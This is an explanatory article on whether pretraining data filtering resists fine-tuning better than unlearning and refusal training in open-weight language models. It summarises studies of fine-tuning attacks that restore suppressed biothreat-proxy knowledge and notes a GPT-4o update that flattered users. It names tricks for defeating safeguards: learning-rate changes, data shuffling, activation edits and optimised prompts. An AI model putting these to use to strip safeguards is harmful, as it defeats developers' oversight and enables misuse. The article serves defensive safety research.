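# How well pretraining data filtering withstands fine-tuning, compared with unlearning after training

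## What is the difference between withholding knowledge from a model and suppressing it?

Pretraining data filtering means removing text about a subject from the training data before training begins, so that the language model does not learn about it. The alternative is to train on everything and alter the model afterwards. Unlearning changes the model so that it no longer shows the knowledge, and refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and continue training the model. Further training easily undoes much of what developers do to a model after it has learned, and researchers have been testing whether it undoes filtering as easily.

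Most of that research concerns biology, because developers are most visibly worried about misuse for biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

### How a model comes to know things

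A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. These start out random, so the model's output is gibberish before training. Training compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or loss. Each adjustment is based on a batch of passages and is called a step. With 16 passages of 2,048 tokens in a batch, one step covers about 33,000 tokens, and 300 million tokens take a little over 9,000 steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of filtering, used roughly these settings to attack its own models.

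The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which uses a broad range of text, amounting to trillions of tokens for large models. Many developers then add a shorter stage called annealing (also known as midtraining), in which they reset the size of the weight updates and use more high-quality and specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. A filter applied only to the pretraining data would leave the specialised text in the annealing data unfiltered.

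Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of capability gains now comes from post-training. The main reason to intervene earlier is that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once absorbed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for both points.

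Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Developers do it during post-training, and anyone with the weights can do it later. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. It needs memory for the whole model and for the training algorithm's running records, so the largest models require a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights, trains a pair of thin matrices, and adds their product to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so it can run on far cheaper machines.

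### What each safeguard changes

Filtering changes the training data but not the training procedure. The developer scans the corpus with a keyword list, a trained classifier or both, and removes documents that look hazardous, so the model never trains on them. This withholds knowledge to varying degrees. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that a filter only estimates which documents teach a subject, and that a model can still learn some of it from the remaining text.

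Unlearning takes a model that has already learned the subject and trains it further, typically to disrupt its processing of hazardous text while leaving everything else unchanged. RMU, a widely used method, scrambles the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) when the text is hazardous. Circuit breaking, which comes from the same line of work, turns those activations away from their original direction. Both methods change the weights, but that does not necessarily remove the information from them.

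Developers of unlearning methods have been fairly open about their limits. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of RMU by training simple classifiers to read the right answers off the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the method does more than mask the knowledge. They also acknowledge that it does not stop someone from restoring hazardous knowledge in an open model. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which introduces a newer method, reports that fine-tuning the unlearned model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the success rate of attacks that seek harmful output to about 40%. The paper concludes that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and recommends it only where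 nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model declines certain requests, but it does not try to remove the knowledge needed to answer them. That knowledge stays in the model, and a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) can sometimes draw it out without any change to the weights. EleutherAI, which trained the filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* study, argues in a blog post of the same title that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little help even if it never refuses to try.

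Filtering and unlearning both require developers to separate the forget domain, which the model should not know, from the retain domain, which is everything it should still know. This is hardest when subjects are closely related. Li and colleagues wanted to remove expert knowledge about dangerous viruses while keeping general biology. Their method largely preserved college biology but also removed much introductory virology, which students and doctors need. Glarou and Jaggi use medicine as a harmless stand-in for the forget domain and measure the damage to biology, the most closely related subject, separately from the damage to unrelated subjects. A measurement of how well the removal withstands fine-tuning means little without such checks, because a developer can always remove knowledge by ruining the whole model.

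### Why open weights change the problem

A company that serves a closed model over the internet can add other protections, such as screening questions and answers, watching for suspicious accounts, and patching or withdrawing the model. Casper and colleagues explain that after an open release, a user who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the screening software, and no central point exists from which anyone could monitor use. The developer also can't recall copies that users have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o when outside evaluations found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues record at more than three million downloads a month.

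The user can also change the model itself. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that this only has to be done once, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no technical skill to download. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself. Tse and colleagues also note that running and fine-tuning the very largest models takes enough computing power and expertise to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. They advise judging an open model by what such an actor could extract from it, rather than by how it behaves at release.

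Tse and colleagues write that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that filtering kept the model from learning. This is true, but the user may still be able to teach the model that capability from scratch. Li and colleagues raised this objection to filtering in 2024, noting that users could inject the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. They favoured unlearning for closed models, where the provider controls the last change before anyone uses the model. When the weights are public, the user makes the last change, so the objection applies to unlearning too. The remaining question is how much fine-tuning it takes to undo each method.

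### Fine-tuning with and without intent

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore a capability that the developer removed or suppressed. The obvious method is to train on text from the forget domain, as O'Brien and colleagues did with scientific papers on biothreat-related topics. Benign fine-tuning is further training for any other purpose, such as adapting a model to a hospital's records or a firm's house style. Researchers imitate it by training on unrelated material such as Wikipedia articles.

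Benign fine-tuning weakens refusal training and unlearning, as adversarial fine-tuning does. Tse and colleagues list this among the accident risks of open models, because a well-meaning user may remove a safeguard without noticing. It also gives someone who wants the knowledge back, but has no text on the subject, an easy way to recover it. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions. Such text teaches almost nothing about the forget domain, so whatever the circuit-broken model recovered most likely came from its own weights.

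### What the standard test contains

Scores in this field usually come from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The published benchmark of Li and colleagues has 3,668 multiple-choice questions across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the biology part has 1,273. Each question offers four answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. The biology questions fall under six headings:

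- dual-use virology
- bioweapons and bioterrorism
- reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material
- research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens
- viral vectors, which gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells
- "expanding access", on developments that make pathogens easier to obtain

None of the questions is meant to be dangerous in itself. Academics and consultants wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and experts then removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private as a check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of the more hazardous material, though it comes from two models and one unlearning method.

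A high score does not show that a model could help anyone build a weapon because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) find that many questions read like a science quiz and that leading models had little room left to improve on the test by mid-2025. They also find that tests of this kind do not measure the hands-on laboratory skill and equipment that real weapons work would need. They consider low scores more informative than high ones because a model that does badly probably adds little risk. The test therefore suits research on filtering, where the aim is a low score that stays low.

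The test is also partly guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they report results on 868 questions that passed a check for guessability, and on a separate version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The test also comes with a collection of 24,453 documents on the forget domain, mostly scientific papers, which served as the attacker's training text. The questions come from the same body of papers, so the attacker in these experiments trains on material that the test covers.

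### The claim and what it leaves open

Suppose a developer trains two models by the same recipe but withholds the forget domain from the first by filtering it out of the pretraining data. The second is trained on the full data, and the developer then uses unlearning or refusal training to suppress what it learned about that domain. An attacker fine-tunes both on the same forget-domain text until each matches the unfiltered baseline, an ordinary model trained on the full data with no safeguard added. The central claim is that withheld knowledge takes more fine-tuning to restore than suppressed knowledge.

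The claim is only that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning does, and some statements of it go too far. In the University of Oxford's press release *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. EleutherAI is more careful in its own account. It reports that adversarial fine-tuning raised every model's WMDP-Bio score, including those of the filtered models. It claims tamper resistance, meaning that a safeguard takes effort to undo, rather than robustness against any amount of good data. Casper and colleagues also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

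It is not settled how much more fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore knowledge that was withheld rather than suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as post-training safeguards, and their filtered models still trailed the baseline after some 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi, working with smaller models of up to about a billion parameters and with medicine as the forget domain, needed only about 0.1 million tokens to bring a filtered model level with the baseline. Adding RMU to the filter raised that to about 0.15 million at the largest size, but this is little evidence of how unlearning would do by itself. The gap between the two studies is enormous, but they used different models and subjects and defined recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to exam questions, while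 Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical text.

This advantage may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They place more hope in the scarcity of suitable text. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. They say it is not well understood how the effort of assembling such text relates to what an attacker gains by training on it.

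## How is the effort needed to restore a capability measured?

Researchers report the size of a fine-tuning attack in training steps, tokens, distinct examples, arithmetic operations or dollars, or as a share of original pretraining. The same attack can look large in one unit and trivial in another. Results also depend on what researchers count as success, how good their attack is, and how they test the model afterwards.

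### One attack in several units

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers on biothreat-related topics, in batches of 16 passages of 2,048 tokens. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens across pretraining and annealing. The other figures are calculated from these.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
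|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 16 × 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Steps | 305 million ÷ 32,768 | about 9,300 |
| Compute | 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens | about 12.6 exaFLOPs |
| GPU time | 12.6 exaFLOPs ÷ 34% of 989 trillion operations per second | about 10 hours |
| Cost | 10 hours at $5 an hour | about $50 |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 305 million ÷ 550 billion | about 0.055% |

An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations. The factor of 6 is a standard approximation of the number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to compute the model's prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 in their own pretraining runs, a higher figure mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. At that rate, the attack would take about 17 exaFLOPs.

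Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs, the processors that do this work, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision, but real training runs fall well short of that. The 34% comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute of models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They also put the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models at close to 10 GPU-hours, or $50, but they used a different method. O'Brien and colleagues report 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, and Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four fine-tuning runs. They are probably right, because if a single run took 34 GPU-hours, the chips would have worked at only a tenth of their peak speed. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper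 resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200, roughly the price of all 34 GPU-hours, without showing the calculation.

Running the attack cost $50, but the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered baseline when it ended. Maiwald and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the $50 the cost of reversing the safeguard.

### What each unit leaves out

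A count of steps means little without the batch size. In comparing their attack with earlier ones, O'Brien and colleagues list 10,000 steps for their own and 1,000 for the attack in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). But their attack used batches of 16, while the earlier one used batches of 64. Multiplying steps by batch size shows that their attack used 2.5 times as many passages (160,000 against 64,000), although it took ten times as many steps.

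Counting tokens avoids this problem but does not distinguish new text from repeated text. The 305 million tokens were two passes through the same collection, so the attacker needed only about half that much text. Each token also takes more compute to process in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues therefore report compute, since their 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as many operations per token as their 650-million-parameter one. Some tokens are also more useful to an attacker than others. The same fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged.

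The number of distinct examples better indicates how much text an attacker must find, and finding text may be a bigger obstacle than compute. But examples vary in length, from a short question and answer to a passage of several pages. O'Brien and colleagues count 80,000 examples in a collection of 24,453 documents, because most of the papers are too long to fit in one example.

A cost in dollars is easy to understand but goes out of date. According to the forum essay, computing hardware gives about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar each year. At that rate, a $50 attack would cost about $18 three years later, even if nobody found a better method. Compute prices also exclude the skill needed to run the attack and the cost of assembling the text.

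Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measure effort as a share of pretraining, which shows how little training an attacker needs compared with the developer. This unit can mislead when models of different sizes have different amounts of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi gave their models about 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter. Between their smallest and largest filtered models, the fine-tuning needed for parity fell only from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens, but as a share of pretraining it fell about twelvefold, mostly because the largest model had trained on nine times as much text. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens and found that the share needed to restore protein prediction rose with size. They note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford.

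Ratios between safeguards have a similar weakness. When Glarou and Jaggi actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, their largest model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to reach parity as it did with filtering alone (2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million). On the assumptions in the table above, that fine-tuning would take under 40 seconds on one GPU instead of about two seconds.

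### When has an attack succeeded?

One approach is to give every model the same amount of fine-tuning and compare the scores at the end. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) does this with 50 documents and at most 500 steps. Its stated aim is to rank unlearning methods, since a stronger attack would recover more from every model. O'Brien and colleagues also fixed the budget in advance, so their result shows how far the filtered models had recovered after 305 million tokens, but not how many more tokens they would have needed to catch up.

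The alternative is to keep training the attacked model until it matches the unfiltered baseline, and report the amount of training needed rather than a score. The precision of this measure depends on how often the researchers test the model. Maiwald and colleagues tested most of their models every 500 steps, or about 131 million tokens, so they report that recovery happened between the last test below the baseline and the first at or above it. Their two smallest models had already recovered the ability to predict hidden parts of viral proteins by the first test, so for these models the researchers can only say that recovery took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs.

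The compute needed to match the baseline also depends on the task. The 3-billion-parameter protein model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to match it at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, but only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs at predicting the effects of mutations.

This matters a great deal for the very low figure from Glarou and Jaggi, who define parity by how well the model predicts text from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Their 0.10 million tokens are only about 50 passages of 2,048 tokens, which can hardly contain the medical knowledge in the fifth of the corpus that the filter removed. More likely, much of the early gain came from adapting to the style and vocabulary of medical papers. This gave the attacked models an advantage over the baseline, an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned on PubMed. The attacked models may therefore match the baseline at predicting text long before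 they match it at answering questions.

The measured effort also depends on the strength of the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and it ended at 53%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size from Meta, scores 72%. An attacker who matched the unfiltered model would therefore still have a model that scores far lower than one already free to download.

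A third measure summarises the whole course of recovery. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests the model after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps of the attack. It rescales each result so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, then takes the average height of the resulting curve. The seven intervals between tests count equally, so the second half of the attack makes up only a seventh of the result. The measure therefore favours safeguards that delay recovery at the start, even if the knowledge comes back later.

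A model that has become worse at everything may also relearn more slowly, so all of these measures can make general damage look like resistance. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method that confines unwanted knowledge to removable parameters, and checked for this problem by repeating the attack on models that started with equal general ability. In that comparison, their method took about as many steps to reach parity as a weak filter, and it beat a strict filter only for roughly the first 100 steps. A fixed-budget test could therefore have ranked the methods differently depending on when it stopped.

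### Why a measured cost is only an upper bound

The measured cost of an attack that restores parity is an upper bound on what the best attacker needs. If one attack takes $50 of compute, another attacker with better data or settings might manage it for $20. A failed attack gives no bound, because it shows only that one recipe did not work within one budget. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and think it likely that other attacks would get more out of their models. Maiwald and colleagues also consider cheaper attacks plausible, since they tested only full-parameter fine-tuning.

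The bound comes closer to the true effort needed when researchers search harder for a better attack. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, chose the learning rate (the size of each weight update) that brought each model to parity fastest. TRIAGE uses one conservative learning rate for every model, which is adequate for a ranking but gives little indication of how much effort a determined attacker would need.

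The choice of training text can matter even more. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used RMU to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about fictional authors. They measured how much of the forgotten material the model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on the forgotten text alone raised the score from 0.05 to 0.14, while mixing in text from the retain domain raised it to 0.76. Testing only the first attack would have made the unlearning look fairly durable.

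*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows how misleading the results of a fixed attack can be, even for models with identical outputs. The experiment rescaled some of the weights in two *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs, then ran the same 293-step attack on the original and rescaled versions. After the attack, the rescaled filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on WMDP-Bio than its original, while the rescaled unfiltered model scored 17.3 points lower than its original. The attack used plain gradient descent, which is sensitive to such rescaling. Other studies also find that the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) affects relearning results.

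### How small changes overturned two safeguards

Qi and colleagues examined two post-training safeguards whose developers had reported strong resistance to fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's internal activations on harmful questions towards random noise. TAR first does something similar for hazardous knowledge, then trains the model further so that the effect survives simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and described it as the first method to prove robust in their rigorous tests.

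Qi and colleagues first repeated the developers' own attacks, running each one five times. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had not shuffled. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks. Two had originally failed completely, and the third had raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. The best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the original model's score. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not wrong, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

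They also found that some attacks on TAR failed because the first few updates were too large and seemed to damage the model. Raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and then lowering it, avoided this and made the attack succeed reliably. Much of TAR's resistance thus seems to have depended on a problem that an attacker could fix with ordinary training settings.

The developers' reporting also made the safeguard look stronger, because they averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which applied the same method to the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and it largely defeated the safeguard. An attacker would use the method that works, so the average is a poor measure of security. O'Brien and colleagues also plot an average, over two full-parameter and two LoRA runs, and show the spread around it, but the result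 of the most effective attack among the four would be more informative.

Qi and colleagues point to the rating of safes, where the TL-15 label means that a safe withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a language model could be just as specific about the methods and budget it covers. Their paper does not conclude that developers must defend against every conceivable attack.

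Changing how the questions were asked raised the WMDP-Bio score of the first released version of TAR, even without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25%, no better than guessing, when the researchers counted the answer letter with the highest probability as its answer. It scored above 45% when they put the questions in its usual chat format and let it answer freely. The developers' second version no longer had this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions. It also scored only 5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, compared with 74% for the model before TAR was applied.

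### What multiple-choice scores measure

A multiple-choice score can also be too high, because a model may pick the right answer without knowing the subject. For example, always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

Their first fix was to remove the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, which left 868. The second was a cloze format, in which the model is given the question without any options and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation. They adjust for length to avoid penalizing long answers, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This format does not work for some questions, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers,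 so they removed 197 of these from the original set, which left 1,076.

| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | Remaining 868 | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strongest filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The filter lowered the score by 24 points on the guessable questions, but by less than 9 on the remaining 868. Some of the guessable questions probably require knowledge of biology, which would explain the larger drop. A model that knows the subject can recognise a true statement among false ones without seeing the question. Removing the guessable questions therefore also removes some evidence of real knowledge.

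The filtered model might also have scored poorly because it had trained on fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and a model with a weaker filter on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those with blocked biology terms. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap barely changed.

Neither repaired test is clearly better for measuring recovery. The strongly filtered model scores no better than chance in the cloze format, but almost 10 points above chance on the 868 questions. The cloze format leaves only about 11 points between chance and the unfiltered baseline, so small errors matter more when judging whether a model has matched the baseline. However, it is less open to test-taking tricks. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by altering their internal activations, multiple-choice scores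 rose considerably but cloze scores did not. They suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, a rise in the multiple-choice score alone is weak evidence that a model has regained the missing biology knowledge.

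## How quickly does suppressed knowledge come back?

Fine-tuning usually brings suppressed knowledge back within a few hundred steps. In one set of tests, a single step recovered more than half of it for most of the post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for about 9,300 steps without bringing them up to the baseline. Post-training safeguards work in different ways, but most seem to leave the knowledge in the weights and only block the model from using it.

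### How each method suppresses knowledge

In refusal training, the developer pairs each hazardous question with a refusal and with the answer the model should not give. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, makes the refusal more likely relative to the answer, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit the change. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts DPO for unlearning by dropping the preferred reply and only making the unwanted text less likely.

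RMU works on the model's internal activations. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give its loss, which in simplified notation is:

L(θ) = mean over F of ‖h(x, θ) − c·u‖² + α × mean over R of ‖h(x, θ) − h(x, θ₀)‖²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L(θ) | the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible |
| θ | the weights of the model during unlearning |
| θ₀ | the original weights, which stay frozen for comparison |
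| F and R | the forget set (hazardous text) and the retain set (harmless text) |
| x | one passage from either set |
| h(x, θ) | the activations at one chosen layer when a model with weights θ reads x |
| u | a random direction of length 1, drawn once before training |
| c | a positive number that sets how far along u the target lies |
| α | a positive number that sets how much the retain set counts |
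| ‖ ‖² | the squared distance between two sets of activations |

The first half of the formula pulls the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point, c·u, and the second half keeps the activations for harmless passages where they were. When the model processes hazardous text, its later layers receive noise, so the model tends to produce gibberish.

The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. Dang and colleagues tested this on a close relative of RMU, which adds the vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. With a fixed vector, the average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because the updates had different directions and largely cancelled out.

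Dang and colleagues apply RMU in the usual way, at layer 7, and change one weight matrix in each of layers 5 to 7. In Zephyr-7B, the chat model that many of these studies use, the right answer to a biology question becomes readable from the activations only around layer 19. The layers that produce the answer thus come well after the ones RMU changes, which may help explain why RMU is so easy to undo.

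Circuit breaking also acts on activations, but it pushes them away from their original direction instead of toward a target point. On harmful text, it penalises any similarity in direction between the trained model's activations and the original model's, until the two are at right angles. As in RMU, another term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

In latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a small change to the model's activations that brings back the unwanted behaviour, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, describe this method as a way to strengthen a model against attack. Developers can combine it with RMU. However, the search changes activations, while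 fine-tuning changes weights, so the method only indirectly prepares the model to withstand fine-tuning.

TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In each round, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard has survived. The developer then adjusts the original model's weights in a way that would have made the attack less successful, while also training the model to keep its general abilities. This takes a lot of compute because every round includes a small attack, and the protection may not extend to attacks unlike the simulated ones.

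### Ten examples were enough

The early results concerned refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied the custom fine-tuning that Meta and OpenAI were encouraging. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through an online service without releasing its weights. Ten examples could be enough to break GPT-3.5's refusals, according to the summary in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Common, harmless training sets also weakened refusals, though less.

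Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, so that a model has nothing to reveal if its refusals fail. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether it actually differs from refusal training. They used the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions, one with NPO and one with DPO. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the DPO version to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects, rather than harmful requests in general. GPT-4 wrote these questions from the WMDP papers, and 80 stock refusals served as the preferred replies. They took the most probable answer letter as each model's answer, so that the score would still reflect any knowledge behind a refusal.

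They then fine-tuned each version on 5 to 1,000 examples and tried several attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where the unprotected model scored 64.4%.

| Condition | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
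| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set recovered 92% of the test points lost to RMU, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples recovered all the lost points in all three cases. Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated, which slightly overstates the difference, since the retain set consists of papers on general biology. But the set excludes the papers on which the test was based and the topics the test covers, and ten examples could hardly teach a model the answers to 1,273 questions.

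Łucki and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations of the original and unlearned models, then removed that component from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. This restored the RMU model's original score without changing any weights, so the weights must still have contained the knowledge needed for the test, and RMU had only blocked access to it. Deeb and Roger found in the same year that fine-tuning on some of the forgotten material also restored other parts of it.

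NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it unlearns more deeply. But it also damaged the model's general knowledge more than RMU did. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the NPO model scored 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for the RMU model and 58.1% for the original. Some of NPO's resistance may reflect that damage.

### One step was often enough

Che and colleagues extended the test to eight unlearning methods, this time on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used each method to train the model on 1,600 passages from the forget set, saved the model at eight points during training, and picked the version that best balanced forgetting with general ability. They then tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or altering its activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

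Gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly while still predicting harmless text well. ELM steers the model towards harmless but coherent text whenever the forbidden subject comes up. PB&J projects activations. The fluency column shows scores from 0 to 1 on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers.

| Method | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Fluency |
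|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

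Every method that kept the model reasonably fluent lost more than 30 points of protection. Circuit breaking best balanced forgetting and general ability before the attacks, but it was not durable. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not help either, as the combination ended up scoring seven points higher than RMU alone. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

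TAR was the exception, but Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable because the model could barely write. Qi, Wei and colleagues had already overcome TAR in 2024 with longer attacks and ordinary changes to the training settings.

Che and colleagues trained nearly all these models themselves, so the developers' own versions might have done somewhat better. They also used only one base model. Neither limitation is likely to change the overall result, because Łucki and colleagues found much the same with a different model and the published version of RMU. Che and colleagues also tested eight versions of Llama 3 8B meant to refuse harmful requests more reliably, including some made with circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR, and found that all eight were vulnerable to tampering.

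### Where things stand in 2026

Unlearning has since become more precise, but this has not made it much harder to reverse. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, introduced K-FADE, which tries to disturb the rest of the model as little as possible. Each step changes the weights as follows:

new θ = θ + η·G⁻¹·g

Here θ is the current weights and η is the step size. The vector g is the direction that most strongly suppresses the forget-set text. The matrix G measures how much the model's output on harmless text would change if the weights moved in a given direction. Multiplying g by the inverse of G shrinks the parts of the step that would disturb harmless text and enlarges the parts that would not. G is too big to compute for a language model, so K-FADE uses an approximation that breaks it into small pieces.

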